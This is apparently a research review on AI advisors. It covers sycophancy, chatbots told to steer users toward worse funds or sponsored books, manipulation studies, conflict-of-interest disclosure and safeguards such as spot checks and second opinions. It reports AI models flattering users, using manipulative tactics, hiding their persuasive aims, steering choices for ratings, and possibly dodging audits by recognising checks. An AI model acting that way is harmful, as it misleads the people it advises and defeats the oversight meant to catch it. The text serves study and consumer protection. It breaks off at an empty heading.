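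The evidence that pleasing people wins their trust is reasonable but mixed. Cheng and colleagues found this effect in all three experiments, and people in the donation experiment thought agreeable advisors were less manipulative. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied 1,364 people over three weeks, some of whom discussed personal matters with an AI while others had none. Compared with people who had a neutral AI, those with a sycophantic one came 0.37 points closer, on a 7-point scale, to being as willing to ask an AI for advice as to ask friends and family. Feeling understood accounted for much of this shift, but greater certainty did not. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, however, people found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, so users may like agreement only up to a point.

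There is very little evidence that models use trust for an aim of their own. The closest case is the booking assistant, which steered users away from what they had asked for. But it did so to get a good rating in the same short conversation, rather than first winning a user's trust and then using it for something else. Williams and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning in private. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to manipulate the user. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so it can't establish the model's aim.

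An assistant that only seeks approval can do harm without any further plan, but its behaviour is fairly predictable because it tends to take the user's side. An assistant that agreed only so that the user would believe it later would be much harder to recognise.

### Can an advisor that agrees steer anyone?

Sycophancy may even make it harder for an advisor to steer people. An advisor that always agrees gives people no reason to change their minds, and if it is trying to get everyone to buy the same product, agreeing with those who don't want it works against that goal. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved further from their initial leaning when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments.

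An advisor can increase sales by choosing when to agree. Suppose 50 customers lean towards buying an extended warranty and 50 lean against it. Without advice, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second buy it, making 50 sales. If an assistant agrees with everyone, those numbers might change to 45 and 5, which is still 50 sales. If it encourages only those who lean towards buying and stays neutral with the rest, the numbers would be 45 and 10, making 55 sales without contradicting anyone. Agreement can also stop people from reconsidering. For example, someone who would otherwise have apologised after an argument might not do so if an assistant agrees that they were right.

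An advisor might also agree with people now to gain influence over them later. The link that Jones and colleagues found between flattery and persuasion suggests this might happen, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery made unwelcome information easier to accept. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) in which an AI's agreement raised people's trust in it but left their attitudes to self-driving cars largely unchanged. That trust might still have affected how they took the AI's next piece of advice. The experiments on track records can't show whether agreement has this effect, because Jones and colleagues made the assistant agree equally often in every group.

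## Advisors instructed to steer people, and whether disclosure protects them

An assistant that only seeks approval tends to lead users toward choices they already favored, but a company with something to sell can instruct its assistant to steer them toward a particular choice. Several research teams have given AI advisors such instructions and counted how many people followed the advice. Some have also tested telling people about the advisor's interest, a remedy regulators often choose.

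### A fund that is worse whatever happens

In most investment experiments, nobody can say for certain that a participant chose badly, since a risky fund may suit one person and not another. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, got round this with two funds that tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees. Investors received 100 units of experimental currency (25p) in each of six rounds and decided how much of it to pay into a fund every time. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. An investor's final value was

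(payment − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth

Growth depends only on the index, so it is the same for both funds. The better fund is whichever leaves more after fees, whether the index rises or falls:

| Payment per round | 2-unit commission, 9% fee | 6-unit commission, 3% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 | 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 |

The funds are equally good at a payment of about 66.7 units. Investors fixed their payment before they saw the exact fees, so the researchers knew which fund was better for each of them, whatever their attitude to risk.

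Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better of two funds. A second group first chatted with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model instructed to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. A third group chatted with another participant, who had to promote one of the funds and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it. The table gives the share of investors in each advised group who then chose the better fund.

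| Advisor | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points or cut it by 29.3, depending on one line of its instructions. The researchers didn't give it any arguments to use. When they asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so when it promoted the worse fund, it could usually have worked out that the other was better.

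The chatbots were better than the lay advisors at steering investors, whether toward the better fund or the worse one. The professionals, who had described themselves as financial advisors on a recruitment site, came closer to matching the chatbots. They advised only 200 investors, and their shortfall against the chatbots when promoting the worse fund could be due to chance.

It's less clear why the chatbots did better. Most investors sent a single message to either kind of advisor, and both kinds mainly talked about fees. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the AI conversations averaged 6.2 out of 9, compared with 4.7 for the human ones. Adjusting for this score shrank the gap in success between AI and human advisors from 12.2 points to 2.2. GPT-5 mini had also written the AI's advice and may rate its own style more highly, although ratings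 by another company's model gave similar results. Algorithm appreciation could also have contributed, since investors knew which kind of advisor they had.

Among investors who had chosen payments of 67 or more, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues conclude that even people who choose well on their own are open to biased advice. But in the group with smaller payments, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice. The other 71.9% picked the fund with the 3% management fee, as most of the first group had. Many investors in both groups may simply have picked the lower percentage, which was right for one group and wrong for the other. If so, the chatbot led them to abandon a rule of thumb, which is easier than changing an informed judgement.

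The investors also had little to lose. For someone paying in all 100 units each round, the worse fund cost about 6 pence on average, and nobody's expected loss was above about 9 pence. Following the chatbot's advice without checking it may have been a sensible way to save effort. A similar gap in pension fees would cost far more over thirty years, and people might check more carefully. However, the UK trial of personal advice found little sign that people became more cautious as the stakes rose.

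### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed them books in a row they could swipe through.

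| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's row, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Choosing at random would have given 20%. Putting the books into a conversation added little, and the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The increase came mainly from the instruction to persuade, which worked about equally well with all five models.

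The models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They praised the sponsored book and explained why it would suit the reader, while describing the other books flatly or adding warnings about them. The flat descriptions and warnings were most strongly linked to successful persuasion. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the models may have used them more with readers who were easy to persuade. Still, the result fits the experiment on product reviews, in which negative AI summaries moved ratings much more than positive ones when people saw them first.

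Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot said afterwards that they had noticed any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. Those instructions also lowered the share of people it persuaded by about 20 percentage points, partly because it disparaged the other books less. A company that fears exposure would have to accept weaker influence, at least with these models.

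The participants weren't necessarily worse off. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were as good on average as the others. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep it as everyone else. Across the experiment, between 30% and 39% initially kept their book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. So the experiment shows how easily a chatbot can redirect a choice people care little about. The fund experiment is better evidence that a chatbot can steer people to something worse.

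### Public policy, finance and health

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of decisions in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion of a national policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a side to promote, and answered again.

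One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Another had the same goal, but its instructions didn't include these tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the studies measure what a conversation adds to slanted text. This is a harder test than comparing the conversation with no advice.

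The published counts give the share of people who began on the opposite side and crossed over:

| Subject | Slanted cards | AI with a side to promote | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI had its largest effect in finance. Participants there could also stake a small bonus on the division they had chosen, and 60% to 62% of those who had talked with the AI did so, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. This shows that people who talked with the AI had more faith in their own plans, which could still differ from the one the AI had promoted. In the other two subjects, the AI made no clear difference to whether people gave up part of a bonus.

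In Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) notes that the AI was least effective on health. This offers little reassurance. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, so the AI had less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its script. A model without that training might be more effective, and a choice between two mild supplements is weak evidence of how an AI would influence someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

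People in India also differed from those in Britain and the US on most outcomes. Sometimes they changed their views less but committed to act more often. Results from British and American volunteers, who make up most of the samples in this field, may not hold elsewhere.

### Frequent manipulation and successful persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every response the model gave in the public policy studies for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the other version. Yet 49% of people switched to the first version's side, compared with 46% for the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

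Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less success, while blaming another group and casting doubt on institutions correlated with more. The correlations are weak, and causation may be reversed if the model used fear when a conversation was already going badly. The checking model agreed with human raters on only 57% of borderline cases.

Manipulative tactics may still work despite this finding. The team counted them only in the policy conversations. In the health conversations, where it didn't count them, the version told to manipulate changed clearly more minds than the other version. The policy result suggests that a company can't judge how much influence an assistant has by counting its manipulative phrases. An assistant that politely offers a one-sided set of facts could use few such phrases and still move nearly as many people.

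### When human advisors admit a conflict of interest

Psychologists have tested what happens when advisors disclose conflicts of interest, as doctors, brokers and auditors have long had to do. The results are mostly discouraging for disclosure as a way to protect people from steering they can't detect.

In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accuracy. Their advisors had better information about the jar, but some earned more when the estimate was too high. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that advisors exaggerated more when the estimators knew about this conflict of interest. The estimators discounted the advice too little to offset the added exaggeration. They earned less with disclosure than without it, and the advisors earned more.

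Exaggeration can more than cancel the extra discounting. For example, if disclosure lowers the weight of advice from 0.5 to 0.4 but the advisor raises the bias from 10 to 15, the judge's estimate shifts by 6 instead of 5.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined why advisors do this. Some exaggerate to offset how much they expect people to discount their advice. Disclosure can also act as a moral licence, because advisors feel that people who have been warned can look after themselves. A smaller group held back instead, expecting people to reject an obvious exaggeration.

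An AI advisor could easily be set to exaggerate whenever users have seen a disclosure. But moral licence depends on a conscience that needs relief, so it would more plausibly affect the people writing the AI's instructions than the AI itself.

A second opinion can help people use a disclosure, but only under demanding conditions. In the 2011 research, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the second opinion helped only when people knew which advisor had the conflict, the bias was plain to see, and both pieces of advice arrived together.

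### Less trust, more compliance

Disclosure can even make people follow advice they have stopped trusting. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, had passers-by choose between two dice, each with its own list of prizes. In a pilot test, almost everybody preferred the prizes for die A. Advisors with a conflict of interest won a prize only if the other person chose die B, and most recommended it. The person choosing could see both lists, so they didn't need the advisor's help to work out which die was better.

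Of the people advised to take die B, 53% took it when the advisor kept quiet about the conflict of interest, and 81% took it when the advisor disclosed the conflict in writing. People who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the advisor and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare this to being approached by a beggar. Once the advisor has said "I gain if you choose B", rejecting the advice also means refusing a request.

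More valuable prizes didn't remove the effect, but changing who made the disclosure reduced it. In a later experiment, 92% followed the bad advice when the advisor admitted the conflict in person. That fell to 72% when the researchers disclosed the conflict with the advisor's knowledge, and to 47% when they did so without it.

Privacy also helped, but only partly. When people chose in front of an advisor who had disclosed the conflict, 88% took die B. When they could change their minds after the advisor left, 50% still wanted it. Among people who made their only choice in private, 59% took die B with disclosure and 15% without. Each group had only about 25 people, but the effect of disclosure appeared repeatedly.

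A chatbot user normally decides alone and has no human advisor to disappoint, so this pressure should be weaker. The pressure could return when a human banker presents the AI's recommendation. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe hypothetical patients whose doctor disclosed that he would gain from a treatment. They trusted him less but felt more awkward about refusing, because refusal would imply that he was corrupt. Few people would worry about insulting a chatbot this way.

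Disclosure can help when advisors are able to avoid a conflict of interest. In three experiments, Sah and Loewenstein found that it deterred such advisors from accepting a conflict, so they had nothing to disclose. This benefit doesn't depend on people knowing how to correct for biased advice. A company might similarly decide against adding a sales target to its chatbot if it had to publish the target.

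*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the conflicting laboratory evidence and argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Real disclosures are vaguer. They can even make an advisor look better, because people may take them as a sign of expertise, as *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) points out.

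### Disclosing what an AI advisor is for

The fund experiment included a disclosure. Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus depending on which fund they chose, but not how large the bonus was or which choice would earn it. The bank's chatbot still had about as much influence as the neutral one, although Greubel and colleagues had expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical.

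When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the margin of error does not rule out a modest effect of disclosure, with up to about 9 more investors in every 100 choosing correctly. The researchers also added a bank's name and its interest together. If people trust banks to know about funds, the name may have cancelled out the warning. A wish to help the other participant, as in the dice experiments, could have done the same.

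The labels on the sponsored books were more specific, since they showed which titles the chatbot was promoting. With these labels, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance, but their standard errors are also compatible with a fall of about 12 points, roughly a third of the increase from the instruction to persuade. They ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

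In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on a flattering chatbot that took the user's side. The 2,610 participants talked with it about a real conflict they had with another person. Some saw a banner that stayed above the chat and said the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably made people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

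The contrast in the title is sharper than the data support. The banners reduced the different measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the reductions in trust were statistically significant, but the reductions in this belief were not much smaller. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an effect as ruled out if the data excluded anything above 0.15, and the data did not exclude an effect that large on this belief. The banners did little to protect people, but the evidence that they did nothing is weak.

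One disclosure had a large effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. They presented the chatbot to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label before and during the chat saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts and evidence, and the order to hide its goal.

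On a 100-point scale, participants with no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw the AI label moved 13.1 points. Those who read the chatbot's instructions moved only 6.3 points. They also mentally argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

The AI label probably failed because, even without it, at least 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. The group that read the instructions already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the extra details in the instructions must have mattered.

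### Why one disclosure worked

| Experiment | What people learned | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues | The bank gains from one of the choices | 34.4% chose the better fund | 35.2% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the chatbot is promoting | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | 12.6-point shift | 13.1-point shift |
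| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its position, method and orders to hide its goal | 12.6-point shift | 6.3-point shift |

*The first row covers only investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund.*

The most obvious explanation is the content of the disclosure. Investors learned that the bank had an interest but not which fund served it. That omission can't fully explain the results, because the book labels did reveal the direction of the bias. But "Sponsored" doesn't tell shoppers that the chatbot will choose its words to talk down every other book. The word describes a product, and shoppers have seen it for years beside ordinary search results. The quoted instructions made the attempt to persuade unmistakable, which is when Cain and Banker would expect disclosure to work. The order to conceal the goal may have been especially damaging, but participants saw all the details together, so the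 experiment can't show which mattered.

Salvi and colleagues' final debriefing supports this explanation. After a full account of the experiment, people who had seen the labels all along were just as likely to give up their book as people who hadn't. They evidently learned something from the full account that they hadn't learned from the labels. However, the drop was only 5 points, and by then people were choosing between their book and a dollar, not between two books.

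The tasks also differed. Many people already have views about public policy, and someone who distrusts a campaign can rely on those instead. An investor who distrusts the bank's chatbot still has to compare a commission with a percentage fee, which more than a third of investors got wrong without advice. A reader with no particular book in mind has no strong reason to avoid a sponsored title that sounds appealing, so ignoring the label may have been reasonable.

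A third difference is between measuring attitudes and measuring choices. Suppose a chatbot raises two readers' liking for a sponsored book by 12 points each, and disclosure cuts the increase to 6. A reader who had liked another book 2 points more still picks the sponsored one, but a reader who had liked another book 8 points more no longer does. Disclosure has halved the chatbot's influence on both readers' attitudes but changed only one reader's choice. Attitude scales also rely on self-reports, and participants who had just read that a chatbot would try to change their minds may have been reluctant to admit that it had.

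But this doesn't explain why the warnings about flattery did so little, since Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people to rate their opinions on a scale. Their banner described what the chatbot "may" do, while the policy card quoted its actual instructions. The stronger result seems most likely due to specific, blunt information about the advisor's purpose, with the task and the measure adding to the difference. Showing investors in the fund experiment the chatbot's real instructions would be a good way to test this.

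Even the successful disclosure left half of the chatbot's influence in place, and it may work less well in real use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr withheld from the chatbot which disclosure each participant had seen, to keep the comparison fair. A company's chatbot would have that information and could adjust its arguments, as the human advisors did in the coin jar experiment. Users may also stop paying attention to disclosure cards after seeing a few dozen.

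### Distrusting good advice

An advisor can have a conflict of interest and still give good advice. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, point out that much earlier research paired conflicts with bad advice, although many practitioners say that honest advice from someone with a conflict is more typical. A disclosure that makes people resist every recommendation does harm when some are good.

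The fund experiment can illustrate the size of this drawback. If a disclosure halved the neutral chatbot's influence in both directions, about 14.7 more investors in every 100 would choose correctly when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, and 11.8 fewer would when it promoted the better one. Investors as a group would gain only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund more than about 45% of the time.

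A disclosure is more useful if it helps people tell which recommendations to doubt and which to believe. If a bank said which fund earns it more, for example, an investor would have reason to doubt a recommendation of that fund and to believe a recommendation of the other. Neither the bank's actual disclosure nor the quoted campaign instructions let people make this distinction, because each participant heard an advisor argue for only one side.

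### What Article 50 requires

European law now requires the kind of disclosure that made no difference in the policy experiment. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must ensure that users know by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Greubel and colleagues note that Article 50 doesn't require companies to reveal whose interests the system serves or what its recommendations are meant to achieve.

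A bank could therefore comply with Article 50 by writing "You are chatting with an AI assistant" above a chatbot instructed to sell the bank's most expensive fund. Other laws may forbid that instruction, but Article 50 would not require the bank to tell the customer about it.

The rule is still useful because some people can't tell whether they are talking to a person, and a company might want its chatbot to be trusted like a human professional or friend. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding is about chatbots that nearly everyone recognises as chatbots. They caution that it doesn't apply to AI-generated posts and pictures in a news feed, where people may not know who or what made them.

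### Aims that nobody discloses

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that companies also be required to disclose their chatbots' purpose and instructions. They acknowledge that this disclosure depends on what the company reports, and want it to be binding and open to audit. A dishonest company could publish harmless instructions and give the chatbot different ones. It could also admit to a minor interest, such as a commission on books, and leave out a more valuable one. Customers who read the admission might think the company had told them everything.

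Publishing the instructions honestly may not be enough to protect people either. In Google DeepMind's policy studies, one version of the model was instructed not to deceive people or make things up, yet 8.8% of its responses still contained a manipulative tactic. Anyone who read those instructions would have learned which side the model was arguing for, but would have had no warning about its appeals to fear and guilt.

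The problem is worse with a misaligned assistant, whose aim comes from its training. A bank might instruct its chatbot to recommend whichever fund suits the customer, and publish this instruction in full. But if the model learned during training that customers give higher ratings to advisors who recommend funds with exciting recent returns, it recommends those. An auditor would find that the published instructions match the real ones. A customer who reads them has a reason to trust the chatbot more, even though its advice is as slanted as before.

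## Safeguards that the findings support

Publishing an assistant's instructions can't reveal an aim that nobody wrote down. Other safeguards are meant to improve the user's decision, the model's training or the company's incentives. Any of them can make people reject good advice along with bad.

### The cost of too much distrust

By Shaw and Nave's figures, an assistant that is right on 80% of questions raises a user's accuracy by 17 percentage points, because its right answers add 20 points and its wrong answers take away 3. If a warning made people respond half as strongly to everything the assistant told them, they would gain 10 points and lose 1.5, so the benefit would fall to 8.5. A safeguard that halved only their response to wrong answers would raise the benefit from 17 to 18.5.

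General distrust can still be better if a dishonest advisor saves its wrong answers for important decisions. In this example, distrust is better once the questions with wrong answers matter almost seven times as much as the others. Few users can tell whether this applies to them, and in most experiments people already give good advice too little weight. The most valuable safeguards therefore help people tell good advice from bad.

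### Answering first and other forced pauses

People often accept an AI's suggestion without working through the problem themselves. Designers can interrupt this habit with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes users stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

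Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

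When the AI was wrong, the pauses more than tripled the share of correct answers, though people without AI did much better. Across all the meals, the pauses made no detectable difference. Judging from the averages, people with a pause were correct about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% without one. On these rough figures, the pauses raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by 5 when it was right, so they would be worthwhile if more than about a fifth of the advice was wrong.

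Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three features, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the designs with pauses more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to do worse with designs they liked and trusted more. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to leave the pauses out.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the pauses mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task, these people's accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. But both groups improved about equally at identifying the ingredient, so the advantage may be limited to harder tasks.

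Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forced pause failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested pauses on 214 people using AI-generated plans for a piece of writing. One design reduced overreliance without adding mental effort, but participants thought a different one was more helpful.

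A persuasive advisor can also talk users out of an answer they have already given. In Jones and colleagues' study, all participants answered first, yet many gave up correct answers they had been very sure of. Typing a first answer into the chat may even help a dishonest advisor tailor its argument to that answer. Users can avoid this by writing their answer somewhere else. According to *AI Watchdog*, there is no known test of whether forced pauses protect against manipulation over a whole conversation.

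### Spot checks with known answers

Spot checks, in which someone asks the assistant questions with known answers, give people the feedback they often lack. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback helped people resist an assistant that had always been wrong, but it seems to have made them more easily persuaded by one that was honest until the last question.

If an assistant slants a share s of its answers and somebody checks k of them at random, then

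chance of finding at least one slanted answer = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Twenty checks have a 64% chance of catching an assistant that slants 5% of its answers, and 59 checks raise that chance to 95%. But checks can detect slant only in the subjects they cover. If an assistant is honest about recipes and slanted about pensions, even a thousand checks on recipes will not reveal the slant. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies also support testing each subject separately. King reports that success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict success in another.

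Regulators can test AI advisors for bias even on the many important questions that have no known answer. A regulator could present a bank's assistant with the same customer twice, changing only which fund earns the bank more. If the recommendation changes too, the assistant is serving the bank. The regulator would need access to the information the bank gives its assistant, including what each fund pays the bank.

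Few people have the time or knowledge to check 59 answers about pensions, so it makes sense for a regulator or consumer group to do it for everyone. A dishonest advisor could try to recognise the checks and answer them honestly, or deceive only people with large sums to invest. The company could also change the assistant's instructions after it passes the checks. Checks would therefore need to resemble ordinary conversations, include large sums and continue after release.

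Users can also check an individual claim against an outside source. Liao and Sundar's verification button reduced belief in false health claims, but the button they tested ran a genuine check.

### Rewards for accuracy

People have little reason to check advice when they lose nothing by being wrong. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more questions correctly, although they still did worse than people without AI. An organisation could apply this by rewarding employees for decisions that turn out well rather than for speed or agreement with the software.

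Rewards work only if somebody eventually learns whether the decision was good, and they can push people towards whatever is easy to measure. They also motivate people to find the right answer without giving them the knowledge to recognise it. Someone with money at stake and no other source may rely more on an advisor that seems to know the subject, and a dishonest advisor can still mislead them on anything the organisation doesn't measure.

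### What a second opinion can do

A user who hears from only one advisor has nothing to compare its answer with. How much a second opinion helps depends on whether the advisors make the same mistakes. Suppose a user averages n opinions, each with an error variance of σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two advisors' errors. A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. The average combines n variances with n(n − 1) shared terms of ρσ²:

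variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If each opinion has error variance σ² and the errors of any two opinions have correlation ρ, the average of three opinions has error variance 0.33σ² when ρ is 0 and 0.87σ² when ρ is 0.8. Averaging more opinions never reduces the variance below ρσ². It does not reduce a shared bias at all, because the average of three answers that are all 20 too high is still 20 too high.

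The table gives the typical error of the average when each advisor's own typical error is 10, apart from any bias.

| Opinions averaged | No bias | One advisor has a bias of 20 | All have a bias of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Three, unrelated errors | 5.8 | 8.8 | 20.8 |
| Three, errors correlated at 0.8 | 9.3 | 11.5 | 22.1 |

Two more opinions help a great deal when only one advisor is biased, even if the advisors' other errors are highly correlated. Second opinions therefore protect better against misuse than against misalignment. Two AI companies are unlikely to have instructed their assistants to sell the same fund, but they may train their models on similar text and human ratings, which could give the models a shared bias that neither company intended.

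### How often AI models make the same mistakes

When two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% expected by chance, and 60% on the second, compared with 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

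In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some agreement beyond chance is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the reason for it matters little to someone asking several models. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which.

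Forecasting errors are similarly correlated. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The formula for the variance of an average implies that n opinions whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. The three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The comparison with people is rough because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions contain more surprises than others.

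*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

A second opinion from another company's model isn't necessarily independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used leading models to judge which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model shared more errors with a Gemma model than with a smaller Qwen model.

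Choosing models for their diversity helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared majority votes by diverse groups of models with votes by equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the reduction was often about one question in 100 or less. The largest reduction was 4.3 questions in 100, on a very hard exam, but the diverse groups also left more of that exam's questions unanswered and got slightly fewer right.

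These studies measure mistakes on questions with known answers. They don't show whether different models would also share a bias towards a product or a company.

### Agreement that looks like evidence

People often don't account for the possibility that two sources share an origin. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with an AI that drew on more than one kind of data. Its advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the different kinds of data agreed, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Participants still followed the advice more when the data agreed. The paper also cites evidence that people can treat dependent sources as independent confirmation even after a warning that only independent support should count.

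A dishonest company could mislead people by having several AI agents with the same instructions pretend to reach a conclusion separately. According to *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people can mistake gradual agreement among agents for accumulating evidence even when the underlying information stays the same. The deception might therefore work better if one agent objected at first and then agreed.

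Agreement between AIs is still useful when they are reasonably accurate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with two AIs changed their answers more readily when the AIs agreed, which made the teams more accurate. They also rejected good advice less often, although agreement could make results worse when both AIs were wrong.

Asking other people avoids the problem of shared training but can make people distrust the AI too much. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that second opinions from peers reduced overreliance on an AI but also made people reject more of its correct advice, no matter how often the peers agreed with the AI. The share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately did not change significantly.

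Users can make a second opinion more independent by not telling the second advisor their own view or the first advisor's answer. This won't help much with advice about a quarrel if both advisors hear the same one-sided account. Two assistants with different names may also run on the same model, and users can't always tell.

### What developers can change

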